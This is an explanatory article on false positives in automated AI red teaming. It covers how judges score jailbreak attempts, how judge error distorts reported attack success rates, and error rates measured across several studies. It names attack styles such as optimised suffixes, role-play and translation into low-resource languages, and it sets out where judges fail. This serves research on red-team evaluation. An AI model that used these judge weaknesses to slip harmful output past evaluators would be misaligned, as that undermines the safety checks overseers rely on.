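# False positives in automated AI red teaming: how often they occur and what they distort

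## How an automated red-team test produces a finding

Red teaming an AI model means deliberately attacking it to learn whether someone could get it to do what its developer has tried to prevent. The model under attack, called the target model, is usually a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The attacker looks for a jailbreak, which is an input that gets the model to produce a response its safeguards are meant to prevent, such as working malware or a defamatory article.

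People first red-teamed models by hand, typing prompts and reading the replies. According to *AMT-X* (2026), a paper on attacks that run over several turns of conversation, Ganguli and colleagues documented manual red teaming at scale, Perez and colleagues used language models to write the attacks, and the HarmBench benchmark tested 18 attack methods and 33 target models under a common procedure. Developers now run automated red teaming in bulk. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, reports over 700,000 GPU hours of automated search for universal jailbreaks, which are single attacks that work across many harmful requests.

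In automated red teaming, software produces the attacks and, in most cases, other software, called the judge, decides which of them worked. Each success the judge records is a finding, which is a claim that an attack made the target model do something it should not. If the attack failed, the finding is a false positive.

### One request through the pipeline

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) divides an automated red-team test into three steps: generating the attacks, collecting the target's responses, and evaluating those responses. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) shows how judges disagree, using an example that is safe to print. Its test request, the harmful request before any disguise, asks for a piece of fake news.

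An attack then changes the request. Some attacks append a string of characters that an optimiser has tuned against the model. Others wrap the request in a role-play, or use a second language model to generate arguments and adjust them to the target's replies. In this example, the target responds with an obviously joking headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and adds that the story is false. If the judge simply searches the answer for a list of refusal phrases, it finds none and records a success, which becomes the test's finding.

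*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) writes the same steps in symbols. An attack $J$ turns the test request $q$ into a prompt $p = J(q)$, the target model $M$ returns a response $r = M(p)$, and the judge $E$ maps the pair $(q, r)$ to a verdict. Because the judge receives the original request rather than the disguised prompt, it can compare the response with what the attacker wanted. Mazeika and colleagues found two earlier set-ups in which the judge received the disguised prompt instead of the original request.

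Last comes the arithmetic. With 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the attack success rate (ASR) is the average verdict:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} E(q_i, r_i)$$

$N$ can be the number of attempts or the number of requests. Suppose a tester draws ten responses to each of 100 test requests, and the judge accepts exactly one response for each of 20 requests and none for the rest. Counted over attempts, the ASR is 20 out of 1,000, or 2%. Counted over requests, it is 20% if one success in ten is enough to score a request as broken. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that the name suggests the first figure, while published ASRs generally give the share of attack goals achieved, under rules for combining attempts that differ between studies and often go unexplained.

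### Why people stopped reading every response

Red-team tests use automated judges instead of people mostly because of cost. In *A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) spent $2,500 on five hired labellers and got 1,361 labelled responses, about $1.84 each. Their automated judge could run and score a dozen jailbreaks on all 313 test requests in about 15 minutes for less than a dollar. At $1.84 each, human labels for that batch would have cost nearly $7,000.

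Batches have also become large. Garak, a widely used open-source scanner, runs a library of ready-made attacks against a model and reports the success rates. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) ran 25 of its attack categories three times against each of three models, which produced about 23,000 responses to judge. Many attack methods also check for success while they are still searching, and waiting for a person to judge every attempt would make the search very slow.

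Human judgement now serves mostly as a reference. In *JailbreakEval*, Ran, Liu and colleagues (2024) reviewed about 90 jailbreak papers from May 2023 to April 2024 and found that human annotation was the third most common method, although researchers often treat it as a proxy for the truth. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 13 used human annotators, 39 used specified classifiers and 35 used language models as judges. Some papers combined methods.

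### Kinds of judge

Judges differ in how they reach a verdict, and also in something more basic: what they get to see.

| Judge | Receives | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal-phrase list | The response alone | Success if no listed phrase appears |
| Moderation classifier (e.g. OpenAI Moderation) | The response alone | A flag for harmful content |
| Safety classifier (e.g. Llama Guard 3) | Request and response | Safe or unsafe |
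| HarmBench classifier | Description of the requested behaviour, and the response | Yes or no |
| Prompted language model | Written instructions and the response, usually with the request | A verdict, or a score that needs a cutoff |
| StrongREJECT rubric | Request, response and scoring instructions | A score from 0 to 1 |

Refusal-phrase matching is the oldest method and the least expensive to run. The list that Wan and colleagues tested has 37 entries, including "I'm sorry" and "I cannot" but also "never" and "is not". A refusal that uses none of the listed phrases therefore counts as a successful attack, and a fully harmful answer that contains the word "never" counts as a failed one. The method is crude but still in use. Erez and colleagues report that 82% of Garak's built-in judges use rules such as string matching.

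A trained classifier is a model fitted to labelled examples for this one job. To build theirs, Mazeika and colleagues had people label 600 responses, then adjusted a prompt for GPT-4 until its verdicts agreed well with the human ones. GPT-4 then graded batches of 10,000 to 15,000 responses. Wherever the verdict of a smaller model, Llama 2 13B, differed from GPT-4's, the team added the case to the smaller model's training set, and they repeated this cycle 15 times. Anyone can download the resulting classifier, and it will not change unexpectedly, as a hosted model can. However, it was trained to reproduce GPT-4's verdicts, so it can also reproduce GPT-4's errors. General moderation classifiers look for harmful content whether or not it answers the request, and they can miss a calm, well-written set of criminal instructions that contains nothing resembling toxic language.

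A general-purpose language model can act as judge without any training, but the instructions it is given vary a great deal. One of the four judge prompts that Wan and colleagues took from the literature shows the model only the response and asks for a harmfulness rating from 1 to 5. Another includes the request and rules against counting very short or vague answers, or answers that merely discuss the behaviour. If the output is a score, someone must also choose a cutoff. The same 1-to-5 ratings gave an ASR of 4.6% with a cutoff of 3 and 1.3% with a cutoff of 5.

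A scoring rubric breaks the verdict into parts. In the StrongREJECT rubric, a language model first says whether the target refused, then rates how specific and how convincing the response is, each from 1 to 5 and rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The score is

$$(1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

A refusal scores 0 whatever else it contains. If a vague but confident answer gets 2 for specificity and 4 for convincingness, those ratings are rescaled to 0.25 and 0.75 and averaged to give a score of 0.5. JADES and JailMeter, two of the six judges in Mu's comparison, use other methods. JADES splits the test request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each. JailMeter extracts the passages of the answer that bear on the request and judges only those.

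### What counts as success

All these programs approximate a decision that somebody has to make first, about what would count as a success if the judging were perfect. Chouldechova and colleagues write $s$ for these "oracle" criteria, the verdict an ideal adjudicator would give, and treat the judge as an often very imperfect stand-in for $s$. A judge's accuracy has no clear meaning until someone has written $s$ down. Yet of the 76 papers in Wan and colleagues' review, 23 gave no definition of harmfulness and only five developed their own. Most of the rest adopted one from earlier work or left it to the judging model.

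Four definitions are in common use.

- *No refusal.* The attack succeeds if the target does not decline. A phrase list applies this definition, roughly.
- *An attempt to comply.* Mazeika and colleagues count a response if the model clearly tried to do what the request asked. A script for secretly recording keystrokes counts even if the code has errors, because they want to measure the model's safeguards separately from its competence.
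- *A policy violation.* In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI scores responses to challenging prompts by whether they contain anything that the relevant company policy disallows.
- *Help towards harm.* Souly and colleagues ask how much useful information the attacker actually got. The faulty keystroke script would score poorly.

The list has no clear order from lenient to strict, because a policy can forbid a sentence that would help nobody and can permit an answer that another company forbids.

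The pizza-powered Tesla headline contains no refusal, so the attack succeeded under the first definition. Under the second, a reader who asks only whether the model tried to comply would count it as a success, because the model produced a false headline on request. But Mazeika and colleagues' full criteria also require the output to be harmful or undesirable, which this one probably isn't. Under the policy definition, the result depends on whether the policy covers misinformation and how it treats labelled jokes. The attack fails if success means help towards harm, because nobody could deceive anyone with the headline.

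Real judges disagree in the same way. In Wan and colleagues' experiments, Llama 3 answered a fake-news request with an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI Moderation flagged the story for violence, while the HarmBench classifier and a prompted judge with written rules let it pass as parody. When the researchers labelled responses themselves, they used a standard that depended on the stakes. For weapons or hacking, an attack succeeded if the model agreed and gave steps towards the goal, even if the steps wouldn't work. For fake news, the text had to be capable of doing harm. When a model agreed to explain bomb-making but then gave a recipe for sauce, they labelled the attack a failure.

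A single document can use several definitions of a failure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) scores one set of prompts by whether responses break company policy, a fixed set of jailbreaks by whether the model refused unsafe assistance, and a set of multi-turn attacks by whether the response could meaningfully facilitate the harmful request. Each definition is defensible, but the resulting percentages are not directly comparable, and a finding is true or false only under a stated definition.

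### False positives, and the question they answer

Once there is a definition, a person can apply it to each response and compare the result with the judge's verdict. The four possible outcomes are shown below, with invented counts for a test with 1,000 responses.

| | Attack succeeded (human label) | Attack failed (human label) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge records a success | 45 true positives | 38 false positives | 83 |
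| Judge records a failure | 5 false negatives | 912 true negatives | 917 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The human labels serve as the reference but can be wrong, so Mu uses the word "agreement" rather than "correctness" when comparing a judge's labels with them.

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that the judge labels as successes. From the second column, it is 38 / 950, or 4%. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that the judge labels as successes. From the first column, it is 45 / 50, or 90%. The judge also agrees with the human labels on 957 of the 1,000 responses, so it looks good on all three measures.

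Someone reading the list of findings needs to know how many of the 83 reported successes are real. Precision is the share of the judge's reported successes that are real. From the top row, it is 45 / 83, or 54%, so the share of findings that are false is 1 − precision, or 46%. Reading the 4% FPR as "4% of findings are false" would understate that share by a factor of more than ten.

The two figures differ because failed attacks vastly outnumber successful ones in this test, so a small share of the failures is nearly as large as the whole set of real successes. The gap narrows as real successes become more common. The numbers in this example are invented, but the gap also appears in Wan and colleagues' data, where refusal matching wrongly accepted 27 of 992 failed attacks, an FPR of 2.7%, and those 27 made up 40% of its 68 findings. The share of automated findings that are false is 1 − precision,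 which a paper that reports only an FPR does not provide.

A finding can mislead even when the verdict is correct. The test request may be a poor one, as when a benchmark classes a request for tips on using adult dating apps as harmful. Or the response may be a fluke that does not recur when someone repeats the attack.

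## How judge errors change the reported success rate

A reported attack success rate (ASR) counts true and false positives together. The mix depends on the judge's error rates and on how often the attacks really work, which is what the tester set out to measure.

### From the true rate to the reported one

Write α for the true success rate, the share of responses that would count as successes if every verdict were correct under the stated definition. True positives then make up TPR·α of all responses, and false positives FPR·(1 − α). Adding the two gives the ASR that a tester should expect to report:

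$$E[\text{ASR}] = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

Precision is the first term divided by the whole:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha}{\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)}$$

Chouldechova and colleagues use the first formula to show how judge error distorts comparisons. The formula is much older than language models. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls it the "classical misclassification relationship" and cites Rogan and Gladen's 1978 work on estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. Both formulas assume one verdict per response. False positives accumulate faster when an attack gets many attempts at each request.

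If a judge with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05 scores 1,000 responses from a well-defended model on which 2% of attacks succeed, it correctly flags 18 of the 20 real successes and wrongly flags 49 of the 980 failures. The reported ASR is 67 out of 1,000, or 6.7%, more than three times the true rate, and only 27% of the findings are real. With 1,000 responses from a weak model on which half the attacks succeed, the same judge flags 450 real successes and 25 failures. The reported ASR is 47.5%, slightly below the true rate, and 95% of the findings are real.

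| True success rate (α) | Real findings per 1,000 responses | False findings per 1,000 responses | Expected ASR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 50 | 5.0% | 0% |
| 2% | 18 | 49 | 6.7% | 27% |
| 10% | 90 | 45 | 13.5% | 67% |
| 33.3% | 300 | 33 | 33.3% | 90% |
| 50% | 450 | 25 | 47.5% | 95% |
| 80% | 720 | 10 | 73.0% | 99% |

The expected ASR rises linearly from the FPR, when no attack works, to the TPR, when every attack works. With this judge, it cannot fall below 5%, however good the model's defences are. This floor also makes improvements look smaller. If a developer halves the true rate from 2% to 1%, the expected ASR only drops from 6.7% to 5.9%.

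### Why well-defended models yield the least trustworthy findings

As a model's defences improve, false findings make up a larger share of the total. In the table, as α falls from 50% to 2%, real findings per 1,000 responses drop from 450 to 18, while false findings rise from 25 to 49. Precision therefore falls from about 95% to 27%, even though the judge has not changed.

Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, a study of tools for automated security testing, express the same relationship as odds. The odds that a finding is real equal the odds that an attack succeeds, multiplied by TPR/FPR. For the example judge that ratio is 18, so odds of 1 to 49 become 18 to 49. They roughly estimate that the pattern-matching judges in most red-team tools have a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3, a ratio of only 3. If 5% of attacks succeed, the precision of these judges is about 14%, so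 about six in seven findings are false. They had encountered this problem with a tool that reported many jailbreaks, most of which were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase.

When successes are rare, lowering the FPR improves precision far more than raising the TPR. At α = 2%, raising the example judge's TPR to 100% would increase precision from 27% to only 29%, while halving its FPR to 2.5% would increase it to 42%.

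A comparison of two commercial models shows the effect in real data. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, tested models from several companies on requests about weapons and cyberattacks, and checked their judge against human labels on 600 responses. In a random sample of 100 responses from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the judge accepted two. The human reviewers rejected both and found no successes among the other 98. For xAI's Grok 4.3, which has much weaker defences, the judge accepted 126 of the sampled responses, and 124 of them were real. The judge's FPR was similar on the two models, at 2.0% and 3.0%, but precision went from zero to 98%. (The Grok sample came from a pool with about equal numbers of accepted and rejected responses. That can distort the FPR, but precision concerns only the accepted ones.)

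The false positive rate on GPT-5.5 is based on only two findings, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.6% to 7.0%. A reported attack success rate of 5% on that model could therefore occur even if no attack had worked. The human labellers struggled with the same imbalance. They first marked five other GPT-5.5 responses as successes that the judge had missed, but reviewers who could not see the earlier labels reversed all five.

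### The break-even point

The reported ASR is too high when α is small and too low when α is large. To find where it crosses over, set the expected ASR equal to α. The equation simplifies to

$$\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha) = (1-\text{TPR})\cdot\alpha$$

On the left are the failures that the judge wrongly accepts, and on the right the successes that it misses. When the two are equal they cancel, which happens at

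$$\alpha^{*} = \frac{\text{FPR}}{\text{FPR} + 1 - \text{TPR}}$$

For the example judge, the reported ASR is too high when the true rate is below one third (0.05 / 0.15) and too low when the true rate is above it.

At the break-even point, the total is right even though a tenth of the findings are false. A judge and a human reviewer can therefore arrive at the same ASR without agreeing on individual responses. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point. The break-even point doesn't measure a judge's quality, because it depends only on the ratio of the two error rates. A judge with a TPR of 0.99 and an FPR of 0.005 also breaks even at one third, but at α = 2% its expected ASR is 2.5%, compared with 6.7% for the previous judge.

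Real judges can have a much higher break-even point. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, found that their judge wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe responses and missed 16.4% of hazardous ones. At those rates, it would overstate the vulnerability of any model on which fewer than about 70% of attacks succeed. But the rates can't have held across the benchmark itself, because the expected reported ASR can't fall below the FPR, and the benchmark's unsafe-response rates were only 11.08% without attacks and 18.65% with them. The judge presumably had a lower FPR there than on the human-labelled responses, perhaps because more of the benchmark's responses were plain refusals. A judge's error rates can change a lot from one set of responses to another.

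Deflation matters most when a claim depends on a high threshold. Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on at least 75% of the requests in a domain. Their judge missed a third of the real successes in biology and had no false positives there. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on every biological request would have an expected ASR of only 67% and would usually fail to qualify. They found no universal biological jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 or Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the judge's errors probably don't fully explain that result. The providers block most biological requests before the model answers, and the earlier Grok 4.3 yielded ten such jailbreaks, so the threshold could be met.

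### Why one judge can rank equal models unequally

If a judge has the same TPR and FPR on every model, and the TPR is higher than the FPR, the expected ASRs rank the models correctly. The differences between models are multiplied by TPR − FPR, which is 0.85 for the example judge, so they look smaller than they are.

Ratios are less reliable, because false positives add to both rates. Maple and colleagues grade each model mainly by dividing its rate of unsafe responses by that of a reference model. This only partly offsets judge error common to both models, though they argue that it corrects for such error. If the true rates are 2% for the reference model and 8% for the model under test, the true ratio is 4, and the grade is Poor, the lowest. With the example judge, the expected rates would be 6.7% and 11.8%, a ratio of about 1.8, and the grade would rise to Fair.

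If the judge's error rates differ between models, even the ranking of the models can be wrong. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems, A and B. Attacks succeed half the time on both systems, and the judge is right on 80% of responses from each, but the expected ASR is 0.46 for A and 0.60 for B.

Each system's TPR and FPR can be calculated from its accuracy and expected ASR. With α = 0.5, accuracy is the average of TPR and 1 − FPR, so an accuracy of 0.8 means that TPR − FPR = 0.6 for both systems. The expected ASR is the average of TPR and FPR, so TPR + FPR is 0.92 for A and 1.20 for B.

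| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Judge accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Expected ASR | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Precision | 83% | 75% |

The judge is more likely to count B's responses as successful attacks, both when the attack worked and when it failed. Accuracy does not show this difference because it counts both kinds of error equally. A's true rate would have to reach 73% for its expected ASR to match B's. At any true rate between 50% and 73%, A would be more vulnerable than B but appear safer.

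Chouldechova and colleagues collect several cases of this with real judges, mostly from older models. Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed that a rule-based judge and a GPT-4 judge both often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive style of safe response for harm, an error that was rare on other models. In the same team's results, the ranking of two models also changes with the judge. Under the rule-based judge, their attack succeeded on 24% of requests to Claude Haiku and 40% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%. Wataoka and colleagues found that language models favour their own outputs when judging. The HarmBench finding that attack success rate falls as responses get longer is more ambiguous. Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that judge error varies with length, since extra text at the end rarely makes a harmful answer harmless.

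Judge error can also differ by attack. Mei and colleagues found that common judges count certain hallucinated answers as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues reason that attacks which append strings of nonsense characters may produce more of these answers, so false positives would raise their ASR. This explanation is plausible, but they did not measure the effect. Huang and colleagues' judge made a more obvious error, flagging responses that contained only end-of-text or unknown-word markers, which they had to filter out.

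In a more recent example, Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks, one of which translates the request into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, then translates the answer back. Across three small models, this attack's ASR was 96.0% with a refusal-phrase list, 62.7% with a trained classifier and 2.7% with a language model following the StrongREJECT instructions. It ranked first among the eight under the first two judges and last under the third. They note that disagreement alone doesn't show which judge is wrong, because the judges may be applying different definitions. But they also read the 50 responses selected for the classifier from Vicuna, one of the models. In 31 of them, Vicuna had only translated the request back into English. The classifier had counted 40 of the 50 as successes, so at least 21 of those 40 were false positives.

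Because α varies between models and attacks, it is hard to tell from ASRs alone how much of a gap between them comes from the judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) avoids this problem by using equal numbers of human-labeled harmful and harmless responses for every pairing of model and attack. The four judges' accuracy still varied with both model and attack, and on average it was only slightly better than chance. However, every response had already passed another judge, so the easy refusals were missing, and accuracy over a complete test would probably be higher.

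Some comparisons between models hold up even when the judge's error rates differ. Timm and colleagues published their judge's error rates for each model and concluded that the errors do not change the relative results. The judge missed similar shares of real successes on Gemini 3.1 Pro (24.7%) and Grok 4.3 (23.0%), but its miss rates on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are unknown because the samples contained no real successes. Their expert-guided search found 385 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, 231 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Judge error could much more easily explain a gap of a few percentage points, but to explain one this large, the judge would have to miss nearly all successes on the last two models.

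### Why more tests do not help

Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish two reasons a reported ASR can differ from the true rate. Sampling noise makes the figure vary slightly from one batch of responses to another, while bias is a systematic error that repeats in every batch. A larger test reduces the noise but not the bias.

In the earlier example, the judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05, and the model's true success rate is 2%. If the responses are independent, a test with 1,000 of them would typically give a 95% confidence interval of about 5.2% to 8.2%. With 100,000 responses, the interval narrows to about 6.5% to 6.9%. The larger test looks more convincing, but neither interval contains the true rate of 2%.

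Significance tests have the same weakness. For systems A and B, with 100 responses each, the expected gap of 14 percentage points is about two standard errors, which is borderline significant. With 1,000 responses each, it is more than six standard errors, and almost any test would show A as safer, even though the real difference between the two sets of verdicts comes from the judge.

A tester can reduce the bias by using a better judge, or by using human labels to measure the judge's error rates. Given those rates, the tester can solve the ASR formula for α, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends. Reusing one labelled set for several models assumes that the judge errs at the same rates on all of them, which *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) calls a "judge-invariance assumption". Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that researchers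 report judge performance separately for each target model and attack method, and observe that jailbreak studies rarely do.

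## Measured error rates of automated judges

Studies that compare judges with human labels report false positive rates (FPRs) from 0.6% to 91% and precision from 22% to 95%. Both extreme FPRs come from prompted language models, so knowing the kind of judge narrows the range very little. No single figure summarizes these results, because each depends on which responses the researchers sampled, what they counted as a success and which model did the judging. Precision also depends on how many of the attacks actually worked.

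The table below draws on six studies. The oldest, *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024), compared six judges before choosing one for a public leaderboard. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) reused human labels from HarmBench. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) labelled 330 responses that contained no refusal, and Mu later ran a different set of judges on the same responses. Recall is the true positive rate. Few studies publish all three rates, so some entries come from counts implied by the study's other figures.

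| Study | Responses (share successful) | What counted as a success | Judge | FPR | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chao and colleagues | 300 (37%) | Objectionable content | Refusal-phrase list | 64% | 45% | 91% |
| Chao and colleagues | Same 300 | Same | HarmBench classifier | 27% | 65% | 87% |
| Chao and colleagues | Same 300 | Same | Llama 3 70B, prompted | 12% | 83% | 95% |
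| Gao | 596 (45%) | Response carries out the harmful behaviour | HarmBench classifier | 16% | 84% | 97% |
| Gao | Same 596 | Same | Phi-3.5-mini, prompted | 13% | 81% | 65% |
| Gao | Same 596 | Same | Qwen2.5-3B, prompted | 0.6% | 89% | 6% |
| Huang and colleagues | 330, no refusals (22%) | Complete, on-topic answer | HarmBench classifier | 21% | 53% | 85% |
| Huang and colleagues | Same 330 | Same | StrongREJECT rubric on GPT-4o mini | 3% | 69% | 26% |
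| Huang and colleagues | Same 330 | Same | JailbreakRadar on GPT-4o mini | 91% | 24% | 99% |
| Mu | Same 330 | Same | StrongREJECT rubric on Qwen3.8-27B | 6% | 81% | 89% |
| Mu | Same 330 | Same | JailbreakBench instructions on Qwen3.8-27B | 12% | 65% | 75% |
| Mu | Same 330 | Same | JADES on Qwen3.8-27B | 4% | 87% | 92% |
| Mu | 400 (about 52%) | Partial or full success | JADES on Qwen3.8-27B | 6% | 95% | About 90% |
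| *A Coin Flip for Safety* | 6,642, all accepted by the judge (22%) | At least partial compliance, even if inaccurate | Fine-tuned StrongREJECT judge | Not measurable | 22% | Not measurable |
| Maple and colleagues | 859 (share not given) | Treats a hazard as acceptable, or gives actionable help | MLCommons ensemble | 38% | Not given | 84% |

Most of these judges run on small or older models, so the table may not show the best that automated judging can do. The judge that Timm and colleagues checked on commercial models in 2026 had FPRs of 2% and 3%, near the bottom of the range.

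### Six judges in 2024

Chao and colleagues had three experts label 200 responses to jailbreak prompts. The experts agreed about 95% of the time, and the majority vote became the reference label. The team then added 100 harmless examples that resemble harmful ones, to see which judges would wrongly label them harmful.

Llama 3 70B matched the human verdict most often, on 90.7% of the 300 examples, followed by GPT-4 on 90.3%. It often refused to judge when given the instructions that Chao and colleagues used for GPT-4, so it needed its own. The smaller Llama 3 8B often refused even with the new instructions. Llama Guard, the first version of the safety classifier, had the lowest FPR of the six at 9.0%, but it missed 61% of the successful attacks. Llama Guard 2 missed only 11%, with an FPR of 13%.

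The refusal-phrase list did worst, with an FPR of 64%, but the added harmless examples may explain most of its false positives. The published rates imply 110 successes and 190 failures, and 100 of those failures are presumably the harmless examples. If the list counted all 100 as successes because they contained no refusal phrase, then 22 of its 122 false positives came from the 90 failed jailbreaks, an FPR of about 24%. A red-team test contains few or no harmless requests, so the list's FPR there would be closer to 24%.

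Refusal matching can still do very badly on real attacks. When Nguyen and colleagues sent harmful requests many times without changing them, it counted every request as broken. A language model following the StrongREJECT instructions counted 50% as broken, and the researchers counted 42% in their own informal reading. If their reading is right, at least 58 of every 100 requests that refusal matching counted as broken were not.

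### One classifier on three sets of responses

The HarmBench classifier appears three times in the table with the same weights, apart from some compression in Gao's test that changed few verdicts. Its FPR still varied with the responses it judged (16%, 21% and 27%), and its recall ranged from 85% to 97%. It did best in Gao's test, which used the validation set that HarmBench's developers had built for this classifier.

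Its precision varied even more, from 84% on Gao's responses to 53% on those of Huang and colleagues. Much of that drop has nothing to do with how well the classifier worked. Attacks succeeded in 45% of Gao's sample but only 22% of the other. With the error rates from Gao's sample and the success rate from the second, precision would be

$$\frac{0.974 \times 0.221}{0.974 \times 0.221 + 0.160 \times 0.779} \approx 63\%$$

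So about 20 of the 30 points come from successes being rarer, and the other ten from higher error rates. The second sample is also harder because Huang and colleagues removed responses with refusal phrases, which are the easiest failures to recognise. They also counted only complete answers as successes, whereas HarmBench's criteria require only a clear attempt, so some of the classifier's "errors" on that sample are probably disagreements about the definition of success.

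Gao also gave three small language models the same short instructions and had them judge the same 596 responses. Human labellers had counted 270 of these as successes, a true rate of 45%. The published figures imply an ASR of 53% with the HarmBench classifier as judge, 36% with Phi-3.5-mini, 8% with Qwen2.5-7B and 3% with Qwen2.5-3B.

The last of these judges had good precision, since 16 of its 18 findings were real. A reviewer who checked only those findings would be reassured, but the judge had also missed 254 successful attacks. Gao did not tune the instructions, and notes that their wording may explain part of the low recall. All three models are also small by current standards.

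### The same instructions on a different model

Huang and colleagues built their test set by running 60 harmful questions through a range of jailbreak methods against GPT-4o mini and discarding responses with phrases such as "I'm sorry". They labelled a response as a success only if the model had understood the request and answered it completely and clearly, and 73 of the 330 responses met that standard.

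They then tried judges from earlier papers, most of them running on GPT-4o mini. The one from JailbreakRadar, a benchmark of jailbreak attacks, accepted 72 of the 73 successes and 233 of the 257 failures, for a recall of 98.63% and a precision of 23.61%. (The paper's text gives the precision as 29.09%, but its results table lists that as the accuracy, and the counts agree with the table.) A judge that accepted every response would have had a precision of 22%, so this judge's verdicts added almost no information.

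A judge built on Llama Guard classified all 330 attacks as failures. Because 257 of them had failed, its accuracy was 77.9%, higher than that of two judges that each found about three-quarters of the successful attacks.

Mu tested six judges. Five ran on a newer model, a version of Qwen3.8-27B altered so that it would not refuse to read harmful text. The sixth, the HarmBench classifier, needs no other model. Mu used the 330 responses and a second set, JailbreakQR, which contains 400 responses from four older models to five kinds of attack. Three people had labelled each of these 400 as failed, partly successful or successful, and Mu counted partial successes as successes.

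JADES did best on both sets. Its FPR was 5.8% on JailbreakQR and 3.9% on the set of 330. Its precision was about 95% on the first and 87% on the second, lower despite the lower FPR because successes were less than half as common there. The samples are too small to show that the two FPRs differ. The 5.8% comes from 11 errors and has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 10%, while the 3.9% comes from 10 errors and has an interval of roughly 2% to 7%.

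The instructions from JailbreakBench reached 85.5% accuracy on the 330 responses, but a judge that flagged nothing would have scored 77.9%. Precision was 64.7%, so 30 of the 85 flagged responses were false positives.

Two groups of researchers tested some of the same judges on the same responses and got different results. The clearest case is the StrongREJECT rubric, which found 26% of the successful attacks in Huang and colleagues' test and 89% (65 of 73) in Mu's. Huang and colleagues suggest that the rubric's abstract criteria make a judge too cautious. That can't be the whole explanation, because Mu's test used the same rubric with a different model. The change of model is the most likely cause, although the two tests also used different temperature settings, which control how random a model's output is. The published figures for the 26% result also fit 314 responses better than 330, perhaps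 because GPT-4o mini gave no usable verdict on the other 16.

JailbreakRadar's results are harder to compare. Mu also ranks it among the weakest judges on the 330 responses, particularly for precision. But on JailbreakQR, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was at least 81.2%. If it had accepted 91% of failed attacks there, as it did for Huang and colleagues, its F1 score could not have exceeded about 71%, even if it had identified every successful attack.

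The difference has three plausible explanations. First, JailbreakQR includes refusals, which are easy to mark as failures. Second, JailbreakRadar counts a response as a success if it gives any of the requested information or expresses willingness to help, as long as it adds something and stays relevant. Such a response would often be a partial success in JailbreakQR and a failure under Huang and colleagues' stricter rule. Third, the judging model was different, which mattered a great deal for StrongREJECT.

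Even the HarmBench classifier scored differently in the two tests. Huang and colleagues measured an F1 of 65.6%, while Mu measured one above 69.6%. The classifier runs on its own fixed model, so the difference must come from something else, such as how each study formatted the input.

A judge may also have an advantage on data from its own developers. Huang and colleagues' judge, JailMeter, reached 97.3% accuracy in their own test. In Mu's test, on the same 330 responses, it fell behind both JADES and StrongREJECT, whose accuracy was 93.0%. The developers of JADES built JailbreakQR, but JADES also came first on the other group's data, which makes its result more convincing.

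In *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026) measured the effect of the judging model. They asked three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters the same yes-or-no question about human-labelled responses from StrongREJECT and HarmBench: does the response comply with the request?

| Judge | F1 on StrongREJECT responses (21% successful) | F1 on HarmBench responses (45% successful) |
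|---|---|---|
| Plain yes-or-no question, three models | 0.07 to 0.58 | 0.03 to 0.65 |
| StrongREJECT rubric, three models | 0.29 to 0.35 | 0.21 to 0.35 |
| Refusal-phrase check | 0.43 | 0.74 |
| Accepting everything (calculated) | 0.35 | 0.62 |

On the HarmBench responses, the check for refusal phrases beat all three models that answered the plain question. The StrongREJECT rubric did no better than accepting every response on either set, although Davis and colleagues had to choose their own cutoff for its scores. With Mu's larger model, the same rubric had an F1 of 85% to 90%. A published rubric evidently needs a capable model to apply it, so a paper that names only the rubric does not fully describe its judge.

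Davis and colleagues also ran attacks on a small Qwen model and changed only the judging model. With the plain yes-or-no question, the ASR for one attack was 6% under one judge and 88% under another. The judge also guided the search for successful prompts, so the three versions of the attack may have differed in real strength. But the ASR still ranged from 0% to 64% for an attack that rewrites each request only once, which gives the judge much less influence over the prompts.

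### Asking a second judge about the first judge's findings

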